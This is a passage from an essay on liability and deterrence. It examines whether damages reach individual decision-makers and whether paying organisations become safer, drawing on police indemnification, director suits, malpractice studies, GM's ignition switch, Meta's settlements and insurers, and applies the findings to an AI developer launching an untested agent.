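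The company has no reason to offer that bonus if it also loses money when she skips the tests. Polinsky and Shavell's model likewise keeps the company liable when the state fines the employee. A personal fine works best alongside a penalty on the company large enough that its board wants her to comply. Prison and industry bans are harder to offset with a bonus, since an executive may refuse to run a real risk of either for any amount of money. For the same reason, a mistaken conviction does far more damage than a mistaken fine.

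## Do consequences reach the individuals who decided?

A rule that forbids employers from paying their employees' penalties works only if employers obey it and nobody finds a way around it. The best evidence about what employers do comes from American policing, where victims often sue the individual officer and records of the payments are public.

### Who pays when a police officer loses a lawsuit

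People who believe the police violated their rights usually sue under a federal statute, Section 1983. A city isn't vicariously liable under this statute, so the victim has to either show that the city's own policy or custom caused the injury or win against the officer. The Supreme Court has assumed that an officer who loses will pay, and it has shaped the law accordingly. For example, officers have "qualified immunity" unless they broke clearly established law, partly because the Court feared that the threat of damages would make them too timid.

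Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, tested this assumption by sending public-records requests to the 70 largest US law-enforcement agencies and 70 smaller ones. She asked how much they had paid between 2006 and 2011 and how much of that had come from officers. She got usable answers for 44 large agencies and 37 smaller ones, which together employed almost 20% of the country's officers.

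| 2006 to 2011 | 44 large agencies | 37 smaller agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the plaintiff received money | About 9,225 (civil rights only) | At least 183 (all kinds) |
| Total paid | About $735m | At least $9.4m |
| Cases in which an officer had to contribute | 37 to 39 | None |
| Officers' total contribution | $151,300 to $171,300 | Nothing |
| Officers' share of the money | About 0.02% | Nothing |

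Almost all the officers who had to contribute worked in New York, where the median contribution was $2,125. Schwartz calculated that a New York officer had a 1 in 308 chance of contributing to a settlement during a twenty-year career. Only one officer in the study had to pay an entire settlement himself. He owed $16,500 because his dog attacked someone while he was off duty.

The figures are less precise than they look. At least 19 of the large agencies kept no formal record of these decisions and relied on what their staff remembered. Some couldn't separate civil-rights cases from car accidents, so Schwartz estimated the split from agencies that could. She argues that her conclusion would change only if the results were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Even if officers had paid ten times as much, their share would have been about 0.2%.

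### How employers get around a ban

In a Section 1983 case, a court can't award punitive damages against a city. Juries awarded punitive damages against officers in 20 of the cases Schwartz found. The awards totaled $9.3m, which judges reduced to just under $4m. In 19 cases the officer didn't have to pay. In the other case, a Los Angeles officer owed $300, which the plaintiff's lawyer never tried to collect.

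Four of the places where juries made these awards appeared to bar the government from paying them. Prince George's County, Maryland, paid a $50,000 award anyway. In Oklahoma City, two officers owed $2,000 in punitive damages and about $101,000 in compensation and legal fees. The parties agreed to replace that judgment with one against the city for the $101,000, and the plaintiffs dropped their claim to the other $2,000. El Paso told Schwartz that it never indemnifies officers, but it pays for their lawyers and spent $279,000 settling 16 cases against them, partly because a small settlement could cost less than continuing to fight.

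In a Massachusetts case, the victim helped shift the cost from a state trooper to the state. The trooper had assaulted him outside a bar while off duty, and the state refused to indemnify the trooper. An arbitrator awarded the victim more than $400,000 against the trooper, who then signed over his right to claim the money from the state in exchange for release from the debt. The victim sued the state, which paid him $580,000, and the trooper paid nothing.

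Everyone involved may therefore prefer a settlement that gets around a ban on indemnification. If the stroke patient won damages from the head of product, he would rather have the company's money than wait for her to sell her house. She would rather not sell it, and the company may want to keep her. All three could agree that the company will pay him and he will drop his claim against her. To prevent that, a court or regulator would have to review the settlement, which might delay the patient's compensation.

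Governments also paid for officers they had fired. In Atlanta, police illegally raided the home of Kathryn Johnston, who was 92, shot her dead and planted marijuana in the house. Three officers received prison sentences of five to ten years and had to pay $8,180 for her burial. The city paid her estate $4.9m, and the officers contributed none of it. Schwartz estimated, very roughly, that prosecutors charged 2,200 officers in the places she studied. Even if every officer who contributed to a settlement had been charged, more than 98% of those charged paid nothing towards one.

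The Atlanta officers lost their freedom because prosecutors charged them. The civil suit cost them no money. A review of the study on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new research, argues that even an officer who is certain of indemnification may dread the stress, publicity and exposure of a lawsuit. The reviewer suspects that some officers would pay to avoid being sued. Schwartz cites other studies in which the threat of being sued had little effect on how officers behaved. Her own figures don't show whether lawsuits deter officers, because she measured who paid and not whether anyone behaved differently.

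### When a city refuses to pay

A city can benefit from threatening not to pay awards against its officers, even if it always pays. New York covered every punitive award against officers it represented from 1996 until at least 2011. According to a lawyer who sued the city, its attorneys nevertheless asked officers on the witness stand about their salaries and children, which might persuade a jury to award less. A risk manager in San Bernardino County told Schwartz that he regularly sent officers a letter reserving the county's right to stop covering them. When they called him in alarm, he assured them that the county would pay.

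In an October 2025 article, Schwartz describes cities using the threat to bargain, protect their budgets and send a political signal, according to The Marshall Project's *Who Should Pay Victims of Police Misconduct?* (2025). She also told the publication that some places seem to be testing how far they can go in refusing to pay.

In Denver, for example, a jury in October 2025 awarded nearly $20m to six bystanders wounded when police fired into a crowded nightlife district. Colorado law makes cities pay civil-rights judgments, but Denver persuaded a judge that the shooting was negligence, not a direct constitutional violation. That left the officer alone owing the money, at least until any further litigation. The same month, a Minnesota court ruled that Minneapolis didn't have to defend or indemnify five officers accused of excessive force during the 2020 protests. Body cameras had recorded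 them planning to fire projectiles at the first people they saw out after curfew. But in October 2026 the city agreed to pay $2m to six people who said police had used excessive force against them during that unrest, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will pay $2 million in excessive force case* (2026).

When a city refuses to indemnify an officer, the officer legally owes the damages, but most officers have little that creditors can take. The law usually protects their homes and retirement savings, so the Denver victims are unlikely to collect much of the $20m from the officer. If cities refuse to indemnify only in the worst cases, the victims of the worst conduct will be the least likely to be compensated.

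Colorado's law tries to avoid this in civil-rights cases by dividing the cost. An officer who didn't act in good faith owes 5% of the judgment or $25,000, whichever is less, and the city pays the rest. But as Schwartz explained in Arnold Ventures' *The Cost of Police Misconduct Litigation*, an officer contributes only if the local government finds that he acted in bad faith, and it may not want to find that about its own employee. The sum is also small by the standards of an AI company. If the manager in the testing example owed $25,000 for an accident after skipping tests, skipping them would cost her $1,250 on average, compared with the $480,000 she gains.

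Police lawsuits are a demanding test of whether employers shield individuals from paying, because the law directs these suits at the officer instead of the employer and sometimes forbids the government to pay. But an executive may be far richer than a police officer, so a claimant might think it worthwhile to pursue the executive personally. Shareholders have tried to reach executives' money through derivative suits.

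### The suit against Meta's directors

In 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had secretly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The following year the FTC fined Facebook (now Meta) $5bn for breaking a 2012 agreement about users' privacy. Shareholders brought a derivative suit in Delaware against Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers. They argued that the defendants had let the violations happen and should reimburse the company for the fine and its legal costs.

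Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* reports that the investors also accused the directors of overpaying the FTC so that Zuckerberg wouldn't have to pay anything himself. The defendants denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on this one. If it was true, Meta used its shareholders' money to protect its chief executive from personal liability. A ban on reimbursing fines wouldn't have prevented that, because Zuckerberg was never fined.

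The case reached trial in July 2025, which is rare for a claim that directors failed in their oversight. The shareholders wanted $8bn, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*, though Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) put the figure at $7bn or more. The trial was due to last eight days, but it ended on the second, after one day of testimony, when the parties announced a settlement. Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel had not yet testified.

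The terms stayed secret for four months, until a court filing in November 2025 revealed that the settlement was for $190m (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million*, 2025). The court approved it in April 2026. One of the shareholders, a Californian teachers' pension fund, called it the second-largest derivative settlement in Delaware's history. But it was about 2.4% of the $8bn, and directors' and officers' insurance paid it.

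The money went to Meta, as it does in any derivative suit. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of it plus $4.8m in expenses, which would leave the company about $128m. Companies usually buy this insurance for their directors, so Meta had probably paid for the policies that compensated it. As a large shareholder, Zuckerberg gained slightly from the payment. The Facebook users whose data Cambridge Analytica had taken received nothing from this settlement.

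Meta's board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection. These changes could matter more than the money. In the hospital case, a well-protected tester might have bypassed the chief executive and taken the safety report to the board. But directors may hesitate to enforce such a policy against Zuckerberg because he controls the votes.

A lawyer for the shareholders said the settlement sent a clear message that even the most powerful directors must take oversight seriously. The defendants spent years under accusation and came within days of testifying in public, but they avoided testifying by settling with insurers' money. An executive at another company might reasonably conclude that she should buy plenty of insurance and settle before testifying.

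### How rarely directors pay

The Meta settlement was unusually large, but the source of the money was typical. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or legal costs with their own money. Outside directors are board members who aren't also the company's managers. The best-known cases followed the accounting frauds at Enron, where directors personally paid $13m, and WorldCom, where they paid almost $25m.

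Directors usually avoid paying personally because both sides in a settlement negotiation have good reasons to agree on an amount the insurance will cover. The directors want to protect their savings, and the claimants' lawyers want to be paid without spending years pursuing individuals' assets. Settling also lets both sides avoid the risk that a judge will find at trial that the directors acted dishonestly, which may allow the insurer to refuse to pay.

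Directors are most at risk of having to pay personally when the company is insolvent, the losses far exceed the insurance and the directors are rich. Enron and WorldCom both met these conditions. An AI developer might too if one of its systems caused a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, though the victims would then be competing with its other creditors.

Black and his co-authors studied outside directors, who are less involved in a product launch than the chief executive. Their figures therefore don't show how often executives pay. They concluded that the main threats to a director who performs badly are lost time, aggravation and damage to her reputation, which insurance can't compensate for.

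### Managers who lose their jobs

Some managers lose much more. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom federal authorities held responsible for misstating a company's accounts, in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the time enforcement ended, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those had been fired. Many also lost money on their shares, paid fines or faced limits on where they could work. Prosecutors charged 28% with crimes, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

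The 93% figure slightly exaggerates the effect of getting caught, because enforcement can take years and some of these people would have left anyway. If one executive in eight left each year for ordinary reasons, nearly half would have left after five years. But ordinary turnover can't explain so many dismissals or any of the prison sentences. Fraud can end a manager's career even when the company pays all the damages.

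The study gives little reason to expect the same after an AI agent hurts a stranger. Federal authorities had named everyone in it, and they can seek to ban people from running public companies or refer cases to prosecutors. The stroke patient's lawyers want money, which they may get without proving which executive was at fault.

A board may also have less reason to dismiss a manager over a harmful AI release than over accounting fraud. Fraud deceives the shareholders, and Karpoff and colleagues found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct cost shareholders more. A manager who released an agent six weeks early may have done what the board wanted, and the resulting settlement may be small compared with the profit from the launch.

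Chief executives sometimes lose their jobs over safety failures. Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. By then regulators had grounded the aircraft worldwide for nine months, at enormous cost to the company and its airline customers. He left with about $62m in pay and pension benefits. His dismissal fits the pattern in the fraud cases, since it followed heavy losses to shareholders. A board would face much less pressure over a single postponed hospital appointment.

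### What an executive could expect to lose

Decision-makers almost never pay damages themselves, but their careers can suffer, and for a well-paid executive this may be a bigger deterrent than any sum a victim could collect from her. Suppose that after an accident, the manager in the testing example would be as likely to lose her job as in the fraud cases if she had skipped the tests, but would keep it if she had run them. Skipping them leads to an accident in one launch out of twenty. She would have to value her job at more than about $10m for the risk of losing it to outweigh the $480,000 she gains by skipping the tests. A senior executive with a lot of unvested stock might well value it that highly.

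If she had only a 20% chance of dismissal after the accident, the job would have to be worth more than $48m to her for the threat of losing it to deter her. The strength of that threat therefore depends heavily on whether the board would learn that she had skipped the tests, and whether it would blame her. A lawsuit can help the board find out if discovery brings out the safety report before she has moved to another company.

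A founder who controls the company has much less to fear than an executive the board can easily fire. Zuckerberg still runs Meta after a $5bn fine and a suit for billions more. A lawsuit can take up a founder's time and damage his reputation, but he is more likely to lose his job through a court order or a criminal conviction than through a board decision.

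## Do organisations act more safely when they pay?

If individuals so rarely pay damages, liability has to work mainly through the organisations that do. Cities, hospitals and carmakers have paid out billions of dollars, so researchers could check whether they became more careful. Some did, but often the payment did not affect anyone who could have prevented the next injury.

### Whose budget pays for police misconduct

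When a city settles a police case, the police chief may lose nothing. Critics had long assumed that the money came from the city's general fund, and some proposed taking it from the police budget instead, so that chiefs would care about settlements. For *How Governments Pay* (2016), Schwartz asked the 140 jurisdictions from her study of individual officers how they budget for lawsuits. She learned how 100 of them do so, and the police agencies in those 100 employed over 26% of the country's officers.

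| | 62 largest agencies | 38 smaller agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Agency contributes nothing | 26 | 24 |
| Agency contributes in some way | 36 | 14 |

Half of the agencies contributed to litigation costs, which is more than the critics had assumed. But several of those that pay from their own budgets don't have less to spend on things like patrol cars as a result. The city gives them a sum for litigation each year. They can't use any leftover money for anything else, and the general fund covers any excess. An overrun may still embarrass the chief politically.

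The same could happen inside an AI developer. Suppose head office gives the product division $50m to cover damages, takes back whatever is left and pays for any overrun. In the testing example, the division would pay for the $20m of tests from its operating budget, while head office would keep the $40m saving in expected damages. Testing would therefore leave the division $20m worse off, even though the company as a whole would gain $20m.

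An agency can also face pressure even when it pays nothing itself. Most small towns rely on outside insurance, and after a run of lawsuits an insurer may demand changes to the agency's policies or staff before it renews cover. Schwartz reports that agencies have closed after they refused and lost their insurance.

It is much less clear whether financial pressure improves policing, and Schwartz found little evidence on the question. Some officials seemed to reduce risk because of what lawsuits cost them, while others said they would have done so anyway. We can't tell from these accounts whether their officers hurt fewer people.

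### What police departments learn from lawsuits

A lawsuit also contains information about which officer used force, what he had been told to do and who else saw it. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), Schwartz relied largely on reports by court-appointed monitors, auditors and federal investigators to examine whether police leaders receive this information. Most departments ignored it. City lawyers handled the cases, and departments often didn't note a suit in the officer's file, investigate the allegation or look at the evidence after the case closed. Some departments had policies for tracking lawsuits, but bad software, careless data entry or deliberate neglect made them ineffective.

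A chief who doesn't know which practices lead to lawsuits can't weigh the cost of lawsuits against the cost of prevention, even if every dollar comes out of her own budget. This is a problem for any theory that assumes officials make that comparison.

A few police departments study their lawsuits, and Schwartz examined five of them in *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012). These departments found allegations that had never reached them as complaints, and the files of closed lawsuits often contained more detail than their internal investigations did. In Portland, Oregon, an auditor noticed a cluster of claims about officers entering homes without a warrant. The officers had misunderstood the law, so the city's lawyers trained them, and such claims became rare.

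We can't generalise much from five departments, especially since outside auditors had pushed some of them to look at their lawsuits. Lawsuits also give a skewed picture of misconduct, because many victims never sue and some who do are mistaken. But the Portland auditor only needed to see that the same problem kept recurring. An AI developer could learn as much from a handful of claims about agents breaking into booking systems, if somebody read them together.

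### Patients who could not sue

Medicine offers a cleaner test of whether liability changes behaviour when the institution pays. For decades, American soldiers treated in military hospitals could not sue for malpractice, but their spouses and children could. The government was the defendant in those suits and paid any damages, and federal law protected the doctors from personal liability. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference in who could sue to estimate how liability affects patients' treatment.

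Soldiers are younger and fitter than many other patients, so comparing them directly with their families would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber therefore looked at what happened when the hospital on a military base closed and both groups had to use civilian hospitals.

| | Before the closure | After the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | No liability | Ordinary malpractice liability |
| Spouses and children | Government pays | Ordinary malpractice liability |

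The closure changes the amount of care soldiers receive by the effect of ordinary malpractice liability. It changes their families' care by that same effect minus the effect of liability when the government pays. Subtracting the families' change from the soldiers' change therefore leaves the effect of liability when the government pays. This assumes that moving to a civilian hospital affects the two groups alike in every other way.

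In the study, immunity from suit reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors gave more care to patients who could sue, even though the government would have paid the damages. This is good evidence that people respond to liability that falls on their employer.

Frakes and Gruber's study is weaker evidence that liability makes patients safer than that it changes how military doctors treat them, because the extra care had no visible benefit. Frakes and Gruber call their findings suggestive, and they could have missed an effect on rare injuries. The doctors may also have been responding to something other than the money. A malpractice payment can lead to an entry in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals consult before they hire a doctor. Military doctors may also dislike being accused of negligence.

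An engineer at an AI company might likewise order tests that lengthen the safety file without finding more faults.

### What malpractice law does for safety

Many other studies have examined whether patients fare better where doctors face more liability. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 of these studies, published between 1990 and 2019, most of which found no connection.

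| What the studies measured | Studies | No association with liability | Some or limited evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Their designs varied too much for Mello and colleagues to combine them into a single estimate.

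These results don't show that abolishing malpractice liability would be harmless. Many of the studies compare places or periods with different limits on damages, so they measure the effect of somewhat more or less liability. A doctor whose insurer pays either way may hardly notice whether the limit is $250,000 or $1m. Unlike most earlier work, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after several states capped damages.

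Another explanation for the weak results is that few injured patients sue. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared medical records with malpractice claims in New York and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Under the economic theory's multiplier formula, damages would have to be at least 50 times the harm to make up for the missing claims, which is far more than any court awards. The malpractice studies may therefore have tested the effect of liability much weaker than the theory calls for.

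Hospitals seem to make better use of lawsuits than most police departments do. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people who manage risk, claims or quality in hospitals, and interviewed several dozen. Her respondents reported that their hospitals had become more open with patients about mistakes and used claims to find weaknesses that their own reporting systems had missed, whereas critics of malpractice law often say that it makes hospitals secretive and so prevents them from learning. The respondents may well overrate their own work, though, and the survey couldn't measure whether patients were safer.

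In the mid-1980s, the American professional society for anaesthetists began collecting closed claim files from many insurers so that specialists could look for patterns no single hospital would see. Tinker and colleagues (1989) reviewed more than 1,000 of these cases and judged that better monitoring equipment could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. The society had adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and anaesthesia became much safer over the following decades. Drugs and training also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from studying the claims.

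### The argument over product liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue against product liability for widely sold products, partly because regulators and customers already push companies to make them safe. The studies they reviewed, of small aircraft, cars and the whooping-cough vaccine, had not found that product liability reduced accidents.

Against this uncertain benefit they set a large cost. They estimated that for every dollar a victim receives, lawyers, insurers and courts consume about another dollar. The testing example shows how much depends on whether customers and regulators would have made the company careful anyway:

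| Cost to society | Company wouldn't test without liability | Company would test anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50m harm | $20m tests + $10m harm = $30m |
| Liability | $20m tests + $10m harm + $10m legal costs = $40m | $20m tests + $10m harm + $10m legal costs = $40m |

Liability saves society $10m if only the threat of damages makes the company test, but wastes $10m if customers would have made it test anyway.

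Goldberg and Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a few studies of unusual industries can't support such a broad conclusion. They also doubted that customers and regulators are as effective as Polinsky and Shavell suppose, and objected to judging tort law only by its costs and benefits. They argued that tort law also lets injured people hold whoever wronged them to account, which is valuable even if it deters nobody.

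In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that planes became less likely to crash once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. But these planes were designed long before they turned 18, so the finding is weak evidence on whether liability leads to better designs.

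Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weakest for strangers like the stroke patient, who could not have chosen a safer agent. No regulator had approved the agent either.

### The General Motors ignition switch

Both sides of the debate can cite the case of General Motors. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, a heavy keyring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM took more than a decade to recall the cars. Its board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why, and he reported his findings in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014).

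Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible, approved the ignition switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. Drivers began to complain about stalling soon after the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. The engineers who investigated classed the fault as an inconvenience because a driver could still steer and brake with some effort. They didn't realise that turning the key also switched off the airbags.

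In 2005 GM considered a better ignition switch. According to emails that Congress later published, it would have cost about 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for tooling, and saved 10 to 15 cents a car in warranty repairs. GM closed the inquiry because none of the possible solutions was "an acceptable business case". The calculation did not include injury claims. Better switches for all 2.6m cars that GM eventually recalled would have cost about $2.7m including tooling, less than the $5m GM paid in 2013 to settle a claim over a single death.

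DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch in 2006 but kept the old part number. This misled the colleagues who later investigated crashes in which airbags had failed. They could see that the failures occurred only in older cars, but DeGiorgio told them the switch hadn't changed.

GM's lawyers knew about the crashes. By 2007 the company also had a report by a Wisconsin state trooper that connected the switch with the airbags, but nobody followed it up. Even after outside counsel began warning them in 2010 that juries might award punitive damages, the lawyers went on settling cases one at a time. Settlements of up to $5m didn't need the approval of the general counsel, who said he first learned of the problem in February 2014. So the lawyers saw what the crashes cost GM, but redesigning the switch was up to engineers who thought it was costing the company a few cents a car.

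A lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died when her Cobalt crashed in Georgia in 2010, eventually brought the facts together. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer bought a replacement switch, compared it with hers and found that GM had changed the part. The lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with this in a deposition in April 2013. GM settled that September and began the recall in February 2014, ten months after the deposition.

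Market pressure and regulation, the two forces that Polinsky and Shavell rely on, had both failed. Customers couldn't see the defect, and the federal safety regulator had decided against investigating in both 2007 and 2010. Discovery exposed the defect, which supports Goldberg and Zipursky's argument. But GM had gone through years of claims and settlements without spending the 90 cents a car to fix it. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

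GM changed after the scandal. It dismissed 15 employees, and the general counsel began reviewing every proposed settlement that involved a death or serious injury. In 2014 the company announced more than 80 recalls covering about 30m vehicles. It also paid $900m to end a criminal investigation and about $595m through the compensation fund. Customers hardly reacted, and GM's American sales rose by about 5% in 2014. The change followed congressional hearings, a criminal inquiry and constant news coverage, so it is impossible to say what the civil suits alone would have achieved.

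### The verdicts against social media companies

The newest evidence comes from companies much more like AI developers. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing features such as autoplay and endless scrolling to make children use their platforms compulsively. The companies deny it. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in the first of these cases to reach trial found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6m, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

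State governments have obtained far more. On 26 August a federal judge approved Meta's settlement with a large group of states, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds that Texas settled separately for more than $1bn, bringing the total to roughly $18bn. That total is a maximum, because Meta has to pay the larger group $12.19bn over ten years and the full $17.1bn only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026).

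Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201bn (Canadian Lawyer, *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*). The times below show how long the company takes to bring in each sum at that rate.

| Verdict, penalty or settlement in 2026 | Amount | Time Meta takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict (against Meta and YouTube together) | $6m | 16 minutes |
| New Mexico child-safety verdict and follow-up award | $942m | Under 2 days |
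| Texas settlement | Over $1bn | About 2 days |
| Settlement with 47 states, required part | $12.19bn | 22 days |
| Settlement with 47 states, maximum | $17.1bn | 31 days |
| New Mexico penalty over data privacy | $25bn | 45 days |

Florida's attorney general, who refused to join the settlement, called it "peanuts". Spread evenly over ten years, the required part comes to about $1.2bn a year, or 2% of Meta's $60bn profit in 2025. But investors saw much of the cost at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that Meta recorded about $10bn of legal expenses for the August agreement in the third quarter of 2026, and that its operating income fell by 37% from a year earlier. The $25bn penalty is larger still, but Meta plans to appeal.

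The settlement may matter more for what it makes Meta do. The main terms, as Hunton and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describe them, are:

- Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can lift these limits.
- Meta turns off their notifications overnight and during school hours.
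- It hides the number of likes from them by default and removes filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- They can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised.
- Meta has to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
- It has a year to set up a system for estimating users' ages, and must find and remove children under 13.
- Parents learn if their child repeatedly searches for terms connected with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.
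- Meta may not make misleading statements about its safety features.
- An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of states choose together, checks all this and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that critics think some of these terms might be unconstitutional if a court or legislature imposed them. Meta agreed to them in the trial's second week, before Mark Zuckerberg had to testify. It may have wanted to avoid his testimony, a large verdict or both.

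Competition also shaped the terms. Meta argues that teenagers who reach the limit on one app move to another. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, Meta's two-hour limit falls to one hour and its payments rise. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets this condition as a way to limit the harm to Meta if they don't. The chief executive in the hospital case might likewise have accepted a six-week delay if her rival had to wait too.

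It is too early to know whether the settlement protects anyone. Teenagers may borrow a parent's password or switch apps, and those who do spend less time on Instagram may not be any happier. The states sued under consumer-protection and child-privacy laws, using powers that injured teenagers don't have, so their success is only indirect evidence about tort. Private suits continue, and in October Meta settled with two more teenagers just before a second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap to face the jury.

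### What the organisations that changed had in common

Charging damages to the budget of the unit that caused the harm helps less than reformers hoped. Military doctors gave more care to patients who could sue, although the damages would never have come out of their hospital's budget or their own pay. Some police departments pay millions in damages from their own budgets with no noticeable effect on the department. But the choice of budget does affect which costs managers compare when they consider a precaution. GM's engineers compared a 90-cent cost with a 15-cent saving because nobody had charged death claims to their budget.

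Information from claims seems to matter more than the size of the payment. Portland's police and the anaesthetists each found a repeated mistake by comparing claims. Both had someone whose job was to look for such patterns, and neither had to wait for a huge award. GM's legal department had the same kind of information for years, but it did not make the cars safer while it stayed there.

Outside oversight helped where an organisation had failed to correct itself. GM's agreement with prosecutors put an independent monitor in the company for three years, and Meta now has its auditor. The longest record of such oversight is again in policing, where the federal government can sue a department over a pattern of violations and obtain a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police Consent Decrees and the Reduction in Civil Rights Litigation*,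 studied 23 departments and found modestly fewer civil-rights suits after the decrees. Fewer suits need not mean fewer violations, and the government picks departments in crisis, which might have improved somewhat anyway.

The developer in the hospital case could copy much of this without a court order. It could charge settlements to the division that launched the agent, have its lawyers send every claim to the safety team and the board, and have an outside firm check what happened next. Its lawyers would probably object to sharing the claims, because the safety team's analysis of one could become evidence in the next.

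## Do insurers restore the incentive or weaken it?

Insurers could also provide outside oversight. They pay for their customers' accidents, so they have a reason to make those customers careful. But a customer who doesn't pay for its own accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout proposes a test under which insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard adds, compared with an uninsured company that faces only liability and market pressure.

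### How a policy changes the decision to test

In the testing example, $20m of tests cut the chance of a $1bn harm from 5% to 1%. The table gives the company's expected cost under different policies, leaving out the insurer's overheads and profit.

| Policy | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50m | $20m + $10m = $30m |
| Full cover, same premium either way | $50m | $20m + $50m = $70m |
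| Company pays the first $100m of a claim, same premium either way | $45m + $5m = $50m | $20m + $45m + $1m = $66m |
| Full cover, premium based on the risk | $50m | $20m + $10m = $30m |

If the premium is the same whether or not the company runs the tests, a fully insured company loses money by running them, because only the insurer gains. A deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays, restores some of the incentive, but it would have to exceed $500m before testing saved the company money.

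A premium based on the risk restores the whole incentive. It also makes the company pay sooner: if it skips the tests, it pays $40m more in premiums before the launch, instead of facing a possible judgment after the responsible manager has left. Trout thinks insurers could correct managers' short-term focus in this way, though he notes that underwriters can also pursue sales this year and leave the losses to their successors.

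To set such a premium, the insurer has to know whether the company ran the tests and how much they help. It can audit the company, make cover conditional on certain precautions, or refuse a claim if the company broke the policy's terms. It can also exclude a type of loss, which leaves the company to pay for it.

An insurer can stop a launch. According to Trout, businesses will rarely buy from an AI developer that lacks general liability and cyber insurance. If the developer's insurer required six more weeks of tests, the head of product could not earn her launch bonus by skipping them.

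### Small towns and their insurers

John Rappaport found that police insurers also acted as private regulators (*How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016, a summary of research he published in full in 2017). They supplied model policies on the use of force, trained officers, inspected departments, and raised the price or withdrew cover when a department did badly. They did this even though their insurance often covers punitive damages and deliberate acts such as assault, which might seem to encourage carelessness.

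*Insurers force change on police departments long resistant to it* (Kindy, 2022) describes how an insurance pool got a police chief in St. Ann, Missouri, to restrict high-speed chases. The chases had injured 11 people in 19 crashes over two years, but lawsuits and bad publicity didn't persuade him to change his policy. Then the pool threatened to cancel the town's coverage, and the town learned that other insurance would cost nearly twice as much. The chief restricted the chases, saying he would otherwise have had to lose ten officers to pay for insurance.

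Rappaport's evidence comes mostly from interviews, so it is more useful for understanding what insurers do than for estimating how many injuries they prevent. It also comes largely from places that can't do without insurance. Large cities tend to insure themselves, according to the LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform*, although some buy cover for exceptionally large judgments. A city that can pay a settlement from its own budget can ignore an insurer's advice on car chases. A start-up selling AI agents depends on insurance much as St. Ann does, but Anthropic and Google are more like New York in their ability to pay settlements themselves.

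### Why other insurers rarely intervened

D&O insurers have had much less effect on their customers. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Baker and Griffith interviewed more than 100 people who worked in or with the industry. Underwriters studied a company's accounts, met its executives and tried to judge its culture, and they charged riskier companies more. But they rarely required a company to change anything or monitored it after selling it a policy. The price differences were also too small to matter much to a large company.

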